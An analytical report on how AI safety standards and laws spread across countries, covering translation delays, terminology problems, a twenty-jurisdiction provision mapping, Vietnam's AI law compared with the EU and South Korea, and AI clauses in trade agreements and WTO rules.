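The Japanese date for 42001 comes from the Japanese Standards Association's edition, *情報技術－人工知能－マネジメントシステム* (2025), and the Colombian date from the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Japan helped write SC 42's standards, according to the Japanese research institute AIST (2025), so its 20 months are a baseline for a country that knew the text well. Among countries that did not help write them, those with known dates took only a month or two longer.

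The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is free to download, unlike an ISO standard. It still took 18 months to appear in Japanese, going by the date on the listing for Tabassi (2024), only two months less than the copyrighted standard took. Copyright therefore does not seem to explain much of the delay in Japan, though it may matter more where the standards body is small and volunteers would translate the text if copyright allowed it.

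Translating the American framework required no permission, but someone had to decide to do it. In October 2023, nine months after publication, US lawmakers asked NIST to translate it "expeditiously". Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Lofgren Lead Letter Urging Multilingual Translation*, noted that NIST had helped to provide dozens of translations of its cybersecurity and privacy documents, and partly credited these for the wide use of its cybersecurity guidance in countries including Canada, Japan and Ukraine. Canada is a weak example, since most Canadians can read the original. The Japanese version of the AI framework came nine and a half months after the letter. An archived January 2025 copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) web page announces it and an Arabic version, and a later NIST leaflet mentions "several languages" but names only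 those two.

Translations can come out quickly when the publisher plans for them, as with the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence by about 100 experts. The UK government, which commissioned it, appears to have published the interim summary in five other languages on the day of publication, based on the update log for DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Translations of the next summary took 20 days, according to DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The same pages offer the full text only in English and have no summary in Portuguese, Hindi or Swahili.

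South Korea's AI Safety Institute translated the whole 2025 International AI Safety Report and added examples of Korean laws and technology. The 2026 edition was already out when the institute published the translation, and it said in *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) that a Korean version of the new edition would follow. When an annual report takes 13 months to translate, readers who depend on the translation are always at least one edition behind.

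### Words that change meaning

Translation can also change what a rule requires. Safety usually means that a system does not cause harm, while security usually means that outsiders cannot attack or misuse it. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 lists the two separately, but many languages use one word for both. Vietnam's catalogue uses *an toàn* in the title of its information security standard and in a title about occupational safety. Vietnamese has other words for security, but a translator who follows the established titles will blur the difference.

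ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on functional safety, which concerns whether protective functions work, such as a machine stopping when a person comes too close. But BAVUTEX's *Công bố tiêu chuẩn mới tăng cường an ninh mạng cho AI*, published on a Vietnamese provincial website, presented it as a new standard to strengthen cybersecurity for AI. A factory manager who read only the headline would pass it to the IT department.

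Richer countries with long experience of standards have the same trouble with translation. IPA (2024), a Japanese government agency for information technology, translated "safe, secure" in a US presidential order on AI as *anshin, anzen*, roughly "peace of mind and safety". This lost the technical sense of security, for which the agency used the borrowed word *sekyuriti* elsewhere in the same document. German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security. The German news site heise translated its own article back into English as *AI Safety Report 2026*, and the removable safeguards on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and alter) became "security parameters".

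A statute's wording determines which tests a company must run. If a law requires *an toàn* testing without defining the term, a developer could argue that a penetration test, in which experts try to break into the system, is enough, even if the regulator wanted to know whether the model itself gives dangerous advice.

"Systemic risk" is confusing even before it is translated, because two of the most widely read English texts use it differently. In the EU's AI Act, it means risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely. The Act's Code of Practice names chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report's interim edition uses the term for labour-market disruption and inequalities of economic power, and treats misuse by criminals and loss of control separately. The 2026 edition also puts labour-market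 effects under systemic risks, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

A ministry might copy the EU's duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" but take the definition of systemic risk from the Safety Report because that is the document available in its language. Developers would then have to assess their models' effect on employment, while a model that helped to make a biological weapon could fall outside the duty. The law's headings would resemble the EU's, but it would cover a different set of risks.

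A national rule can get the term "general-purpose AI model" wrong in two ways. First, the common Chinese phrase for general-purpose AI is also the usual one for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly every task. A duty on makers of that system would bind nobody today. Second, the rule can drop the word "model". The EU's Act separates the model from the products that companies build on it, and places its general-purpose duties on the model's provider. The Safety Report, which covers science and not legal duties, often uses just "general-purpose AI". A law with that wording could apply to a small company that had built a chatbot on somebody else's model. The international vocabulary is of limited help, since SC 42 was still drafting an amendment on generative AI when India's standards body compiled its list.

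The legal status of a translation varies. CEN's rules give a translation that a member makes and notifies to CEN the same status as the English, French and German versions, so any translation error becomes part of an official text. EU statutes have 24 equally authentic language versions, which judges can compare when one is unclear. A country that copies the Act into its own law usually has only one version, and its courts don't have to consult the original.

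### Which delay is longer

The delay seems to come mostly from waiting for someone to put a standard on the work programme, rather than from translation. New Zealand, where English is the working language, did not issue 42001 until 2025. Slovenia published the English text without translating it and took 22 months, while Japan translated everything and took 20. These are only three countries, and Japan's experts had the advantage of knowing the drafts.

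The EU case most clearly separates language delays from other delays. The EU published the AI Act in all its official languages at once, so translation caused no delay, but the lack of technical standards still set back the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. Brazil's delay in setting up an AI supervisor is also unrelated to language.

A lack of auditors has held up certification for longer than translation has, although much of that delay arose in the international committee. Every country had to wait until 2025 for an agreed standard on auditors. Japan issued its version of that standard on 20 August 2026, according to the date on JSA (2026). This was 32 months after ISO published 42001 and exactly a year after Japan issued its version of 42001. Firms could get certified before then, and NTT DATA, a large Japanese technology company, obtained a certificate in November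 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介* by its manager 伏田 (2026). Certifiers can work from the international text, so the lack of a national version is a smaller obstacle than a lack of competent people.

Little is known about how many competent people there are outside the richest countries. The British standards body began its survey of its counterparts' AI work with 15 "pioneers" such as Canada, Germany and Singapore, according to McGarr's *National Standards Bodies in the global AI landscape*. None of the 15 was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

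Testers are probably scarcer than auditors, because finding out what a model does is harder than checking a firm's procedures. This shortage also adds to the delay from translation. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns against treating tests in other languages as translation alone. Tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks have to fit the local language, institutions and threats, or they can miss gaps in its safeguards. A ministry can translate a testing requirement in a few weeks, but adapting the tests takes people who understand both the weapons and the country. In South Korea, the AI Safety Institute's own experts translated the Safety Report, which took time away from testing models.

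Based on the available dates, a planned translation takes weeks for a summary and less than a year for a full framework, while a lack of standards, supervisors and auditors has caused delays of at least a year and often more. These delays overlap, so adding them would overstate the wait. Language matters most where nobody translates the text, and the delay there has no end date. Once a country has a usable text, the remaining delay comes mostly from a shortage of people.

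## What gets copied and what is left out

A government with a usable text must still decide which duties to keep. So far, the subjects and vocabulary of AI safety rules have spread much further than the obligations. The most detailed evidence is the mapping by Schwab and colleagues.

### Twenty jurisdictions, read provision by provision

The sample is the EU plus nineteen countries and territories that host no frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. France and Canada qualify because published estimates put the models of their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, below that threshold. The others include Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Japan and the UK.

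Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same list of terms everywhere. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models. Any clause on loss of control, or on AI that helps people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, counted automatically. The 101 documents they included, from statutes to national strategies, contained 382 relevant provisions.

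The researchers sorted the requirements into four areas, covering the time from before a model's release until after something goes wrong. They recorded 205 confirmed absences, where a completed search found nothing in an area. Most trackers leave a blank instead, which can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked.

| Area | Jurisdictions with at least one provision | What is usually missing |
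|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | 16 | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the result to an authority |
| Evaluation and verification | 16 | Only 6 of 136 provisions are binding, and most leave the pass mark unstated |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 18 | 56 per cent of the 127 prohibitions name no way of noticing a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | 10 | Only 3 of 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence |

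The count of sixteen jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas includes Taiwan. The researchers' table lists an evaluation provision for Taiwan, but their text does not. Without Taiwan the total is fifteen, the figure in their conclusion. Both totals include Chile, whose only document is a bill that has not passed.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are binding. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. France and Germany are among the ten because their binding rules come from the EU.

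Schwab and colleagues' best-known finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. But they also list two binding evaluation provisions that apply to the company that built the model, including Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Both can be true only if Article 30 is weaker than a duty to test. It seems to be, since it mainly provides state support for testing and certification and asks operators of high-impact AI to try to get certified beforehand.

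The method has limits beyond its hand-picked sample. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's Act, which helps explain why the EU scores highest. The AI model Claude proposed the coding for about 80 per cent of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the official text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction, but no one on the team read Korean, Arabic, Hebrew or German well.

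The dataset also covers what documents require, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms take ministry guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding provision in the dataset. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. The 22 per cent figure therefore understates the rules' practical force in some places, and may overstate it where a binding law has no active regulator.

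### Definitions without duties

Of the 101 documents, 42 define general-purpose AI or an equivalent term. Only five of the 20 binding documents contain a definition: the EU's Act, South Korea's Act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Of the 81 non-binding documents, 37 contain one. Non-binding documents, such as strategies and guidelines, are thus nearly twice as likely as binding ones to define the term.

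Some documents, such as the UAE's 2025 white paper on responsible AI and Singapore's guidance on personal data in generative AI, define the class of models concerned but impose no duties. Fifteen binding documents impose duties without defining the class. Most of these fifteen adapt older law on subjects such as online safety, elections or crime.

The definitions are also narrower than the idea they borrow, because more than two-thirds of the 52 do not mention the ability to perform many kinds of task. Twenty-seven define generative AI, usually by the content it produces, and only eight define general-purpose AI by name. A small image generator can meet a definition based on content, while a powerful model that plans and acts without producing media might not.

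The EU and South Korea are the only two jurisdictions with a measurable threshold. The EU's is 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, though a developer above it can still argue that its model carries no systemic risk. South Korea's is 10<sup>26</sup>, and a model must also meet tests of whether it is state of the art and how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore face the EU's heaviest duties but none of South Korea's equivalent ones.

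Other countries have copied the EU's category of high-risk uses far more often than its category of models. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction other than South Korea that had adopted the model classification by name. High-risk uses are carried out by local hospitals, banks or employers, while the developer of a large model is usually in another country.

### The EU, South Korea and Vietnam, clause by clause

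Vietnam's science minister told the National Assembly that the draft AI law took its safeguards for high-risk systems from the EU and South Korea, and that its measures to promote AI were similar to Japan's, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The government has since published the full text in English as *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026).

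| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Banned uses, high risk, transparency duties, minimal risk | Duties for high-impact and generative AI, with no banned tier | High, medium and low, plus a separate list of prohibited acts |
| High-risk list | Eight areas of use, plus AI in regulated products | Broad areas such as energy, health, hiring and loans | 46 systems in six sectors |
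| Duties on high-risk providers | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, conformity assessment | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight, records | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, conformity assessment |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Documentation for all; evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports for those with systemic risk | Risk assessment and management above the threshold | None specific to these models |
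| Main regulator | AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (roughly €20,000) | No amount in the law; a government decree sets it |

Vietnam's risk tiers look like the EU's, but the same practice can fall into different tiers. The EU bans AI that infers pupils' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Vietnam treats systems that monitor learners with facial recognition, gaze tracking or emotional data as high-risk, but lets providers assess these systems themselves. The EU also bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's religion or race. Vietnam allows systems that classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes if an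 outside body certifies them.

Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems, issued by the Prime Minister's office on 30 June 2026, is longer than the EU's but covers less of daily life. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the 46 entries in English. Thirty-one concern transport, and 25 of those concern aviation, including the allocation of boarding gates. The two healthcare entries are both for surgical systems, so diagnostic software is left out. The list also omits hiring and migration, which the EU's covers. Only six of the 46 systems need outside certification.

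The wording of each entry narrows the list further. In the EU, a system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever the size of the loan. In Vietnam, a lending system is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the result, and the loan reaches a size set by the central bank. A bank can therefore avoid the high-risk label by having an officer independently approve each result. Whether this protects borrowers better depends on how often the officer disagrees with the software.

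Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties apply only to systems on the list. The list affects the timing of the requirements as well as their depth. The law took effect in March 2026, but the list took effect only on 15 August, and the first deadline for listed systems is 1 March 2027. In practice, Vietnam's high-risk duties will start nine months before the EU's, although the two laws' formal dates suggest a gap of 21 months.

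Vietnam went further than the EU on some points. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must compensate the victim and can then seek repayment from the provider or developer. The EU's AI Act has no such rule, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Vietnam's duty to report AI incidents is also broad, covering every AI system, while the EU's reporting schedule applies to high-risk systems. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) gives Vietnam's deadlines as 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones. The EU generally allows 15 days, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. But Vietnam's reports must go through a national AI portal, which had not opened by early June 2026.

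### How the model duties disappeared

Vietnam dropped the duties on general-purpose models while drafting its AI law. The consultation draft of autumn 2025 copied the EU's approach. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the draft would have required every developer of such a model to document it and respect intellectual property, and developers of models with systemic risk to also evaluate them and secure them against attack.

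By 25 November the government had cut these duties in a new draft, along with data-localisation and registration requirements for foreign providers, according to Dinh (2025), in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*. The law that passed on 10 December mentions general-purpose models only in clauses on public investment and research. According to index.vn, a later decree clarified that providers must classify AI systems by risk but not models, unless a model is a component of a particular system.

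Vietnam's final law also leaves out the figures for fines that appeared in earlier drafts. VietNamNet reported that the early draft allowed fines of up to 2 per cent of a company's revenue in severe cases, and of its global revenue for repeat offences. The November draft kept the global revenue figure for repeat offences involving prohibited systems.

Vietnam's finished law has no duties on general-purpose models, but its drafters had written some and removed them within about two months. This is not visible from comparing the two finished laws. The removal matters for a forecast because a country that never considered a duty may adopt it once it hears of it, whereas Vietnam's government had already considered these duties and decided against them. The other changes in the November draft suggest that the government wanted to make the law easier for foreign companies, but the timing alone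 cannot prove that this was the reason.

### Measuring how much a country copied

One way to measure copying is text reuse. A program breaks two laws into short runs of words and counts how many occur in both:

share reused = (runs in the new clause that also occur in the original) ÷ (all runs in the new clause)

In *Text as Policy* (2020), Fridolin Linder, Bruce Desmarais and colleagues tested a more refined text-comparison method on about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures. Bills that experts had classified as covering the same policy shared a lot of text, so the method works well when legislators write in one language and freely borrow each other's wording.

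Comparing wording works less well across languages, as two clauses of Vietnam's law show. The counts below compare three-word sequences in the government's English translation with those in the corresponding EU clause.

| Vietnamese clause | Three-word runs | Also in the EU clause | Share reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | 47 | 18 | 38% |
| Ban on exploiting vulnerable groups | 41 | 1 | 2% |

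Vietnam's definition scores high, but Vietnam could have taken the wording from the OECD, as the EU did. Its ban scores close to zero, although the idea is very close to the EU's. A different translator would also have produced different scores.

Provision coding, the duty-by-duty check behind a depth score, avoids the language problem. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) codes whole laws, scoring the binding AI rules of five jurisdictions on eleven features, including sanctions, enforcement and public consultation. Schwab and colleagues code individual provisions, which is slower but shows more about depth.

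The EU and Vietnam both ban AI systems that exploit vulnerable people, but the wording of the bans differs on intent. The EU's ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting a vulnerable person's behaviour in a harmful way, even if nobody intended it. Vietnam's, in translation, covers exploitation "in order to cause harm". A company that targeted lonely teenagers to sell them something, and harmed them as a by-product, would probably break the EU's rule but might not break Vietnam's. A coder who recorded only whether each law contains the ban would miss this difference.

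Coding also depends on the criteria for what to include. Schwab and colleagues found no provider outside the EU with a binding duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. Vietnam's law requires developers, defined to include anyone who trains a model, to notify the authorities when an AI system causes a serious incident. This duty could apply to a foreign company whose model runs inside a Vietnamese chatbot. But the law does not specifically address general-purpose models, so a test limited to rules specific to them might miss it.

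Neither method shows where a clause came from. Researchers need successive drafts, explanatory notes and ministers' statements to trace that, and many governments publish few of these. Vietnam's clauses are unusually easy to trace because its minister named the foreign models and law firms summarised the drafts as they appeared.

### Adaptation and dilution

A country that changes a foreign rule may be adapting it to serve the same purpose in local conditions, or diluting it by keeping the heading but reducing the protection. Readers cannot tell which from the wording. A better test is whether an enforceable rule in the new country still addresses the harm that the original clause addresses.

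By that test, several Vietnamese changes are adaptations. The high-risk list has seven entries on ethnic affairs and religion, which the EU's list does not treat as a separate area. They include systems that decide who receives benefits under ethnic policies or stop payments on suspicion of fraud. Such systems pose real risks where the state distributes support this way. A provider that has assessed its system under data protection law can also use that assessment in its risk file, which saves paperwork without losing information.

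Vietnam appears to have weakened the European rule on emotion monitoring in schools by replacing a ban with a duty, and providers check their own compliance. It is harder to judge whether the rules on hiring are also weaker. Vietnamese labour law forbids discrimination at work, which gives rejected applicants some protection, but nobody has to check the software before an employer uses it.

A foreign rule can work better when the country importing it adapts it. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard argued this in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), a study of 49 countries, most of which had imported their formal legal systems. They measured how well law worked in practice using ratings of courts, corruption and the risk that a government would seize property or break contracts. Countries that had adapted the imported law, or whose people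 already knew its principles, did better than countries where neither was true. How a country received its law mattered more than the legal family the law came from.

Their explanation is that people use and defend laws that make sense to them, which gives judges and lawyers cases to learn from. A law that meets no local need goes unused, and the institutions around it stay weak. The evidence concerns whole legal systems, mostly imported in the nineteenth century and often under colonial rule, so it applies only loosely to a single AI statute. It still suggests that a depth score that penalises every departure from the original will sometimes rank countries in the wrong order. A similar problem arises with bank capital rules, because some regulators outside the Basel Committee had good reasons to leave out parts of the package.

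Other scholars study laws that governments adopt mainly for show. *Looking Like a State* (2013), by Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere because lenders, donors or investors reward the form. *Sham Constitutions* (2013), by David Law and Mila Versteeg, finds that many countries fall far short of respecting the rights their constitutions promise.

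The AI data may show the same pattern. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 27 specify no mechanism for detecting a breach, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Some of these prohibitions are criminal laws, however, which, like most criminal laws, rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

A lack of enforcement powers is weaker evidence that a country set up its AI evaluation body for show. Of the eleven jurisdictions with such a body, only the EU has given it power to act on its findings. But the UK's AI Security Institute does substantial work without that power, testing the strongest models in the world. A study like Law and Versteeg's on AI laws would need records of inspections, fines and corrected products, and most of these laws are too new to have any.

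### Leaving out duties when there is no developer

Vietnam's decision to drop the model duties can be defended. No company there builds models near the EU's threshold, so the duties would have applied almost entirely to foreign firms that Vietnam has little power to inspect or punish. A regulator with few specialists would have had to read safety reports about models that European authorities were already examining. Local companies that fine-tune foreign models might have needed lawyers to find out whether the rules covered them. The regulator may do better to focus on airports, banks and schools, where the state already has inspectors.

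Schwab and colleagues are sympathetic to this view. They suggest that rules focused on uses, public purchasing and supervised firms are a different design, not a failed attempt to regulate models. Such rules reach organisations that already answer to a regulator. For example, a financial supervisor can send guidance to its banks and ask about it at the next inspection without waiting for a new law.

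The weakness of that approach is that a model's dangerous abilities come from its training, and every product built on the model inherits them. Vietnam classes a general chatbot as medium-risk rather than high-risk, so it must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and its provider must explain its safety measures if inspectors ask. Nobody has to test whether it would help someone make a weapon. The EU's Code of Practice does not entitle Vietnam to its signatories' test results, and developers outside the Code may have no results to share.

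Rules borrowed from other fields leave a similar gap, because a duty to report fraud, data breaches or service failures does not cover other harms caused by an AI model. No country in the sample has a body that collects reports across models, so the same fault could appear in several products without any one authority seeing the pattern.

South Korea's approach is a compromise. Its threshold places little burden on regulators and companies while few models cross it, but gives the government a legal basis to act when one does. It is weaker than it looks, because a model must meet all three conditions and the maximum fine is trivial for a large developer. Still, amending a decree to lower a threshold is usually quicker than passing a law to create one.

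The argument for leaving out model-level duties depends on Vietnam continuing to have no developers of general-purpose models, but the law is meant to change that. It makes research on these models a national priority and commits the state to investing in them as public infrastructure. If the policy succeeds, Vietnam will have its own developers but no model-level duties to apply to them.

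## What trade agreements carry

Vietnam's drafters could decide which foreign requirements to keep, but a country's existing trade agreements can narrow that choice before drafting starts. A preferential trade agreement gives its members better access to one another's markets than outsiders get. The *TAPED Codebook* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025) describes a database of 477 such agreements, 247 of which have provisions on digital trade. A small but growing number contain a clause on AI. Many more limit what a regulator can ask of foreign software companies, often without mentioning AI.

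### From a passing mention to a separate article

In 2019, China and Mauritius signed one of the earliest trade agreements to mention AI. According to Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, the mention was incidental and had no real connection to how anyone builds or uses AI systems. Agreements with separate articles on AI followed in 2020. A UN database that Kushe and Mugdha cite lists the digital economy agreement signed by Australia and Singapore in August as the first. But Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, point to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June. The database may leave out DEPA because it counts only free trade agreements. DEPA is a standalone agreement, while the Australia-Singapore agreement amended an existing free trade agreement.

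By November 2023, Li and Tanita could find five agreements with provisions specifically on AI.

| Parties | Signed | What the AI clause adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, New Zealand, Singapore (DEPA) | June 2020 | Explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values |
| Australia, Singapore | August 2020 | Sharing of research and industry practices |
| UK, Singapore | February 2022 | A risk-based approach, technical standards, algorithmic transparency |
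| UK, New Zealand | February 2022 | References to the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI |
| South Korea, Singapore | November 2022 | Australia–Singapore's wording on the importance of AI, repeated word for word |

The five agreements involve only six countries in total, and Singapore is a party to four of them. Their AI clauses are 150 to 350 words long, and none defines AI.

More agreements have followed. Kushe and Mugdha counted 18 that dealt with AI to some extent by December 2025. They also cite an October 2025 figure from the World Trade Organization (WTO) that 2 per cent of trade agreements have an explicit AI provision. Two per cent of the 477 agreements in the database would be about ten, so the WTO probably applies a stricter test.

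### What a typical clause requires

Under Article 31 of the *Australia-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (official text from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry), for example, both governments "shall endeavour" to promote "frameworks that support the trusted, safe, and responsible use of AI technologies" and to take international principles into account when developing them. They must also cooperate on AI in line with their own policies, for instance by sharing research.

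Neither government has to write AI rules. A government that does only has to try to consider what international bodies have recommended, and can then decide differently. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller classify "shall endeavour" as non-binding because the other party cannot bring a claim over a failure to comply. Li and Tanita reach the same conclusion about all five agreements.

The practical cooperation comes from a separate memorandum on AI, which Australia and Singapore signed in March 2020, before the treaty, and renewed in December 2024. According to DFAT's *Australia-Singapore MoU on Artificial Intelligence*, its aims include sharing best practices, easing access to AI technologies, markets and talent, and supporting ethical governance frameworks.

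There is little evidence that these clauses lead to legislation. Of the six countries in the five agreements, only South Korea is known to have enacted a comprehensive AI law, and it began work on such a law two years before signing its agreement with Singapore. Four other governments outside the EU are known to have such laws, and none of them is party to any of the five agreements. Six countries is a small sample, but the clauses can be satisfied without legislation, so they were unlikely to produce much of it.

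### An index that measures data rules

*Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) provides the most detailed scoring of such agreements. It scores 16 agreements involving 50 countries in five areas: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. In each area, an agreement can earn up to five points for each of three features.

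| Points | Structure | Location | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Footnote | Side agreement | Recognises an issue |
| 2 | General mention within an article | Annex | Encourages action |
| 3 | Sub-article | Interpretative note | Recommends action |
| 4 | Specific article | General mention in the main text | "Shall endeavour" |
| 5 | Specific chapter | Dedicated section in the main text | Enforceable obligation |

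An agreement can score up to 15 points in each of five areas, for a maximum of 75. In the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries, the rule on data flows scores 14, with 4 points for having its own article, 5 for a dedicated section and 5 for binding language. The ban on forcing companies to use local computers also scores 14, and the privacy rule scores 12. The pact has nothing in the other two areas, so its total is 40, or 53 per cent, which is also the median for the sample.

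Khorana and Mahate's main finding is that agreements converge faster on which areas they cover than on how strongly their clauses bind governments. When an agreement deals with one of the five areas, the clause usually sits in the main text, but its legal force varies much more. RCEP, a large Asia-Pacific agreement, has binding articles on data flows and computing facilities, but footnotes let each government judge whether its own exceptions are necessary. Coverage has not converged in every area. All 16 agreements deal with data flows and 12 with privacy, but only seven cover the location of computing, four cover open government data and one covers infrastructure.

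The index provides very little information about safety, because none of its five areas covers testing models, reporting incidents or preventing misuse. The CPTPP, which is not among Li and Tanita's five agreements with AI provisions, scores 40, while DEPA, which has a whole article on AI, scores 30. In the country ranking, the EU comes thirteenth of 24, just behind Vietnam, although the EU has the stricter AI law.

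Individual scores may also be unreliable. Khorana and Mahate say the Australia–Singapore agreement only asks each side to "endeavour" to allow data transfers and has no rule on computing facilities. But the treaty text bans restrictions on both, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. Scoring these bans like the CPTPP's would raise the agreement's total from 30 to 47. The broad pattern of binding rules on data and soft ones on AI is more reliable than any one score, since Li and Tanita also found it.

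### Whether soft clauses affect trade

If non-binding clauses had no effect on business, governments would have little commercial reason to sign them. Sisto and van der Marel tested this in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*. They selected 22 types of provision that matter to AI and found 537 examples in 137 agreements, about 60 per cent of them binding. They used a survey of European firms to identify the industries that use AI most. With a gravity model, a standard way of estimating how policies change trade between pairs of countries, they then tested whether trade in those industries was higher under deeper agreements. The model controlled for yearly shocks to each exporter and importer, fixed features of each pair such as distance, and each pair's own trend.

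Deeper binding provisions were associated with about 13.2 per cent more trade in AI-intensive industries, and deeper non-binding provisions with about 11.8 per cent more. Binding provisions seemed to affect data protection and customs duties for digital goods, while non-binding ones seemed to affect data flows and newer subjects such as data sharing and technical standards.

The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Both estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient threshold. They hold with four-year intervals, and a version of the model covering all industries gives roughly 13 per cent for binding provisions and 8.5 per cent for soft ones. But both original estimates lose significance when the model also includes earlier or later values of the same provisions.

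The results also provide almost no evidence about AI articles like Article 31. Most of the 22 types concern data, customs duties, standards or intellectual property. The trade figures end in 2020, and the Australia–Singapore agreement took effect only that December. The study is reasonable evidence that soft digital cooperation can help trade, but whether soft AI clauses do so remains untested.

### The WTO's rules on standards

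WTO rules reach far more countries than any AI clause, because the organisation has 166 members. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers mandatory product rules, voluntary standards and the procedures for checking compliance with them. Suppose a member wants to regulate AI in medical devices:

1. The government looks for a relevant international standard, including one that is nearly finished. If there is one, it must use the standard as a basis for its rule, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose.
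2. If the rule follows the standard and serves a recognised aim such as health, safety or national security, WTO law presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Other members can try to prove otherwise.
3. If there is no standard, or the rule departs from it, and the rule may significantly affect trade, the government must notify other members while it can still change the draft.
4. It must then allow reasonable time for written comments, discuss them on request and take them into account. Estonia's standards body accepts comments for 40 days after a notification, according to EVS's *TBT notifications*.
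5. After publishing the final rule, it must leave a reasonable interval before the rule takes effect, so that foreign producers can adapt.

In an emergency, a government can adopt the rule at once, but it must notify the others immediately and still consider their comments.

This procedure favours ISO texts. A country that bases its rule on an ISO standard can skip steps 3 and 4 and benefits from the presumption. Skipping a 40-day comment period saves little time, since the first AI laws took 14 to 20 months to come into force. The larger benefit is that a small ministry can rely on the standard instead of preparing its own technical justification. For exporters, this adds to the customer pressure that helped to spread ISO 9001.

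The same rules can discourage a government from going further than the standard. It may have to explain its reasons to any member that asks, and answer complaints in the WTO's committee on technical barriers. The agreement recognises each country's right to protect health and safety at the level it considers appropriate, provided that the rule restricts trade no more than necessary. But defending a stricter rule takes lawyers and engineers, and the countries with the fewest of them often had little part in writing the standard. The agreement asks members to help write international standards only "within the limits of their resources".

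ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's procedures, not what its AI models can do, so a government that wanted compulsory tests for dangerous abilities could argue that the standard would not achieve the government's aim. That seems a good argument, but the government would have to be ready to make it. Once an international standard for testing generative AI exists, such as the one Singapore has proposed, other countries will find it easier to require tests but harder to require ones that differ from the standard.

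The agreement may not apply to much of AI, however. It covers trade in goods, and *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) treats whether AI fits within it as unsettled, although countries already notify AI measures to the committee. A car or scanner with AI inside is clearly a product, but a chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service. The pull towards ISO standards is therefore probably strongest for AI in physical products and weakest for the duties on model developers that few countries have adopted.

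Governments can also complain under the WTO's rules on services. Kanth reports that at a June 2026 meeting of the services council, China severely criticised the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act for judging countries partly on non-technical risks. Such a complaint does not suspend a rule, and the EU can ignore one more easily than a small country that depends on the complainant's market.

### Source code and local computers

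Some trade clauses directly limit what regulators can demand. Article 28 of the Australia–Singapore agreement prevents either country from requiring access to a company's source code as a condition of selling software there. A law that made every foreign AI developer hand over its code before launch would break this rule.

The article still lets regulators demand code for an investigation, inspection, examination or court case, if they protect it from disclosure. They can also require a company to change its code to comply with the law. It is unclear whether a routine check before release counts as an "examination" or as a banned condition of sale. This matters for AI safety because checks are most useful before a dangerous model is on the market.

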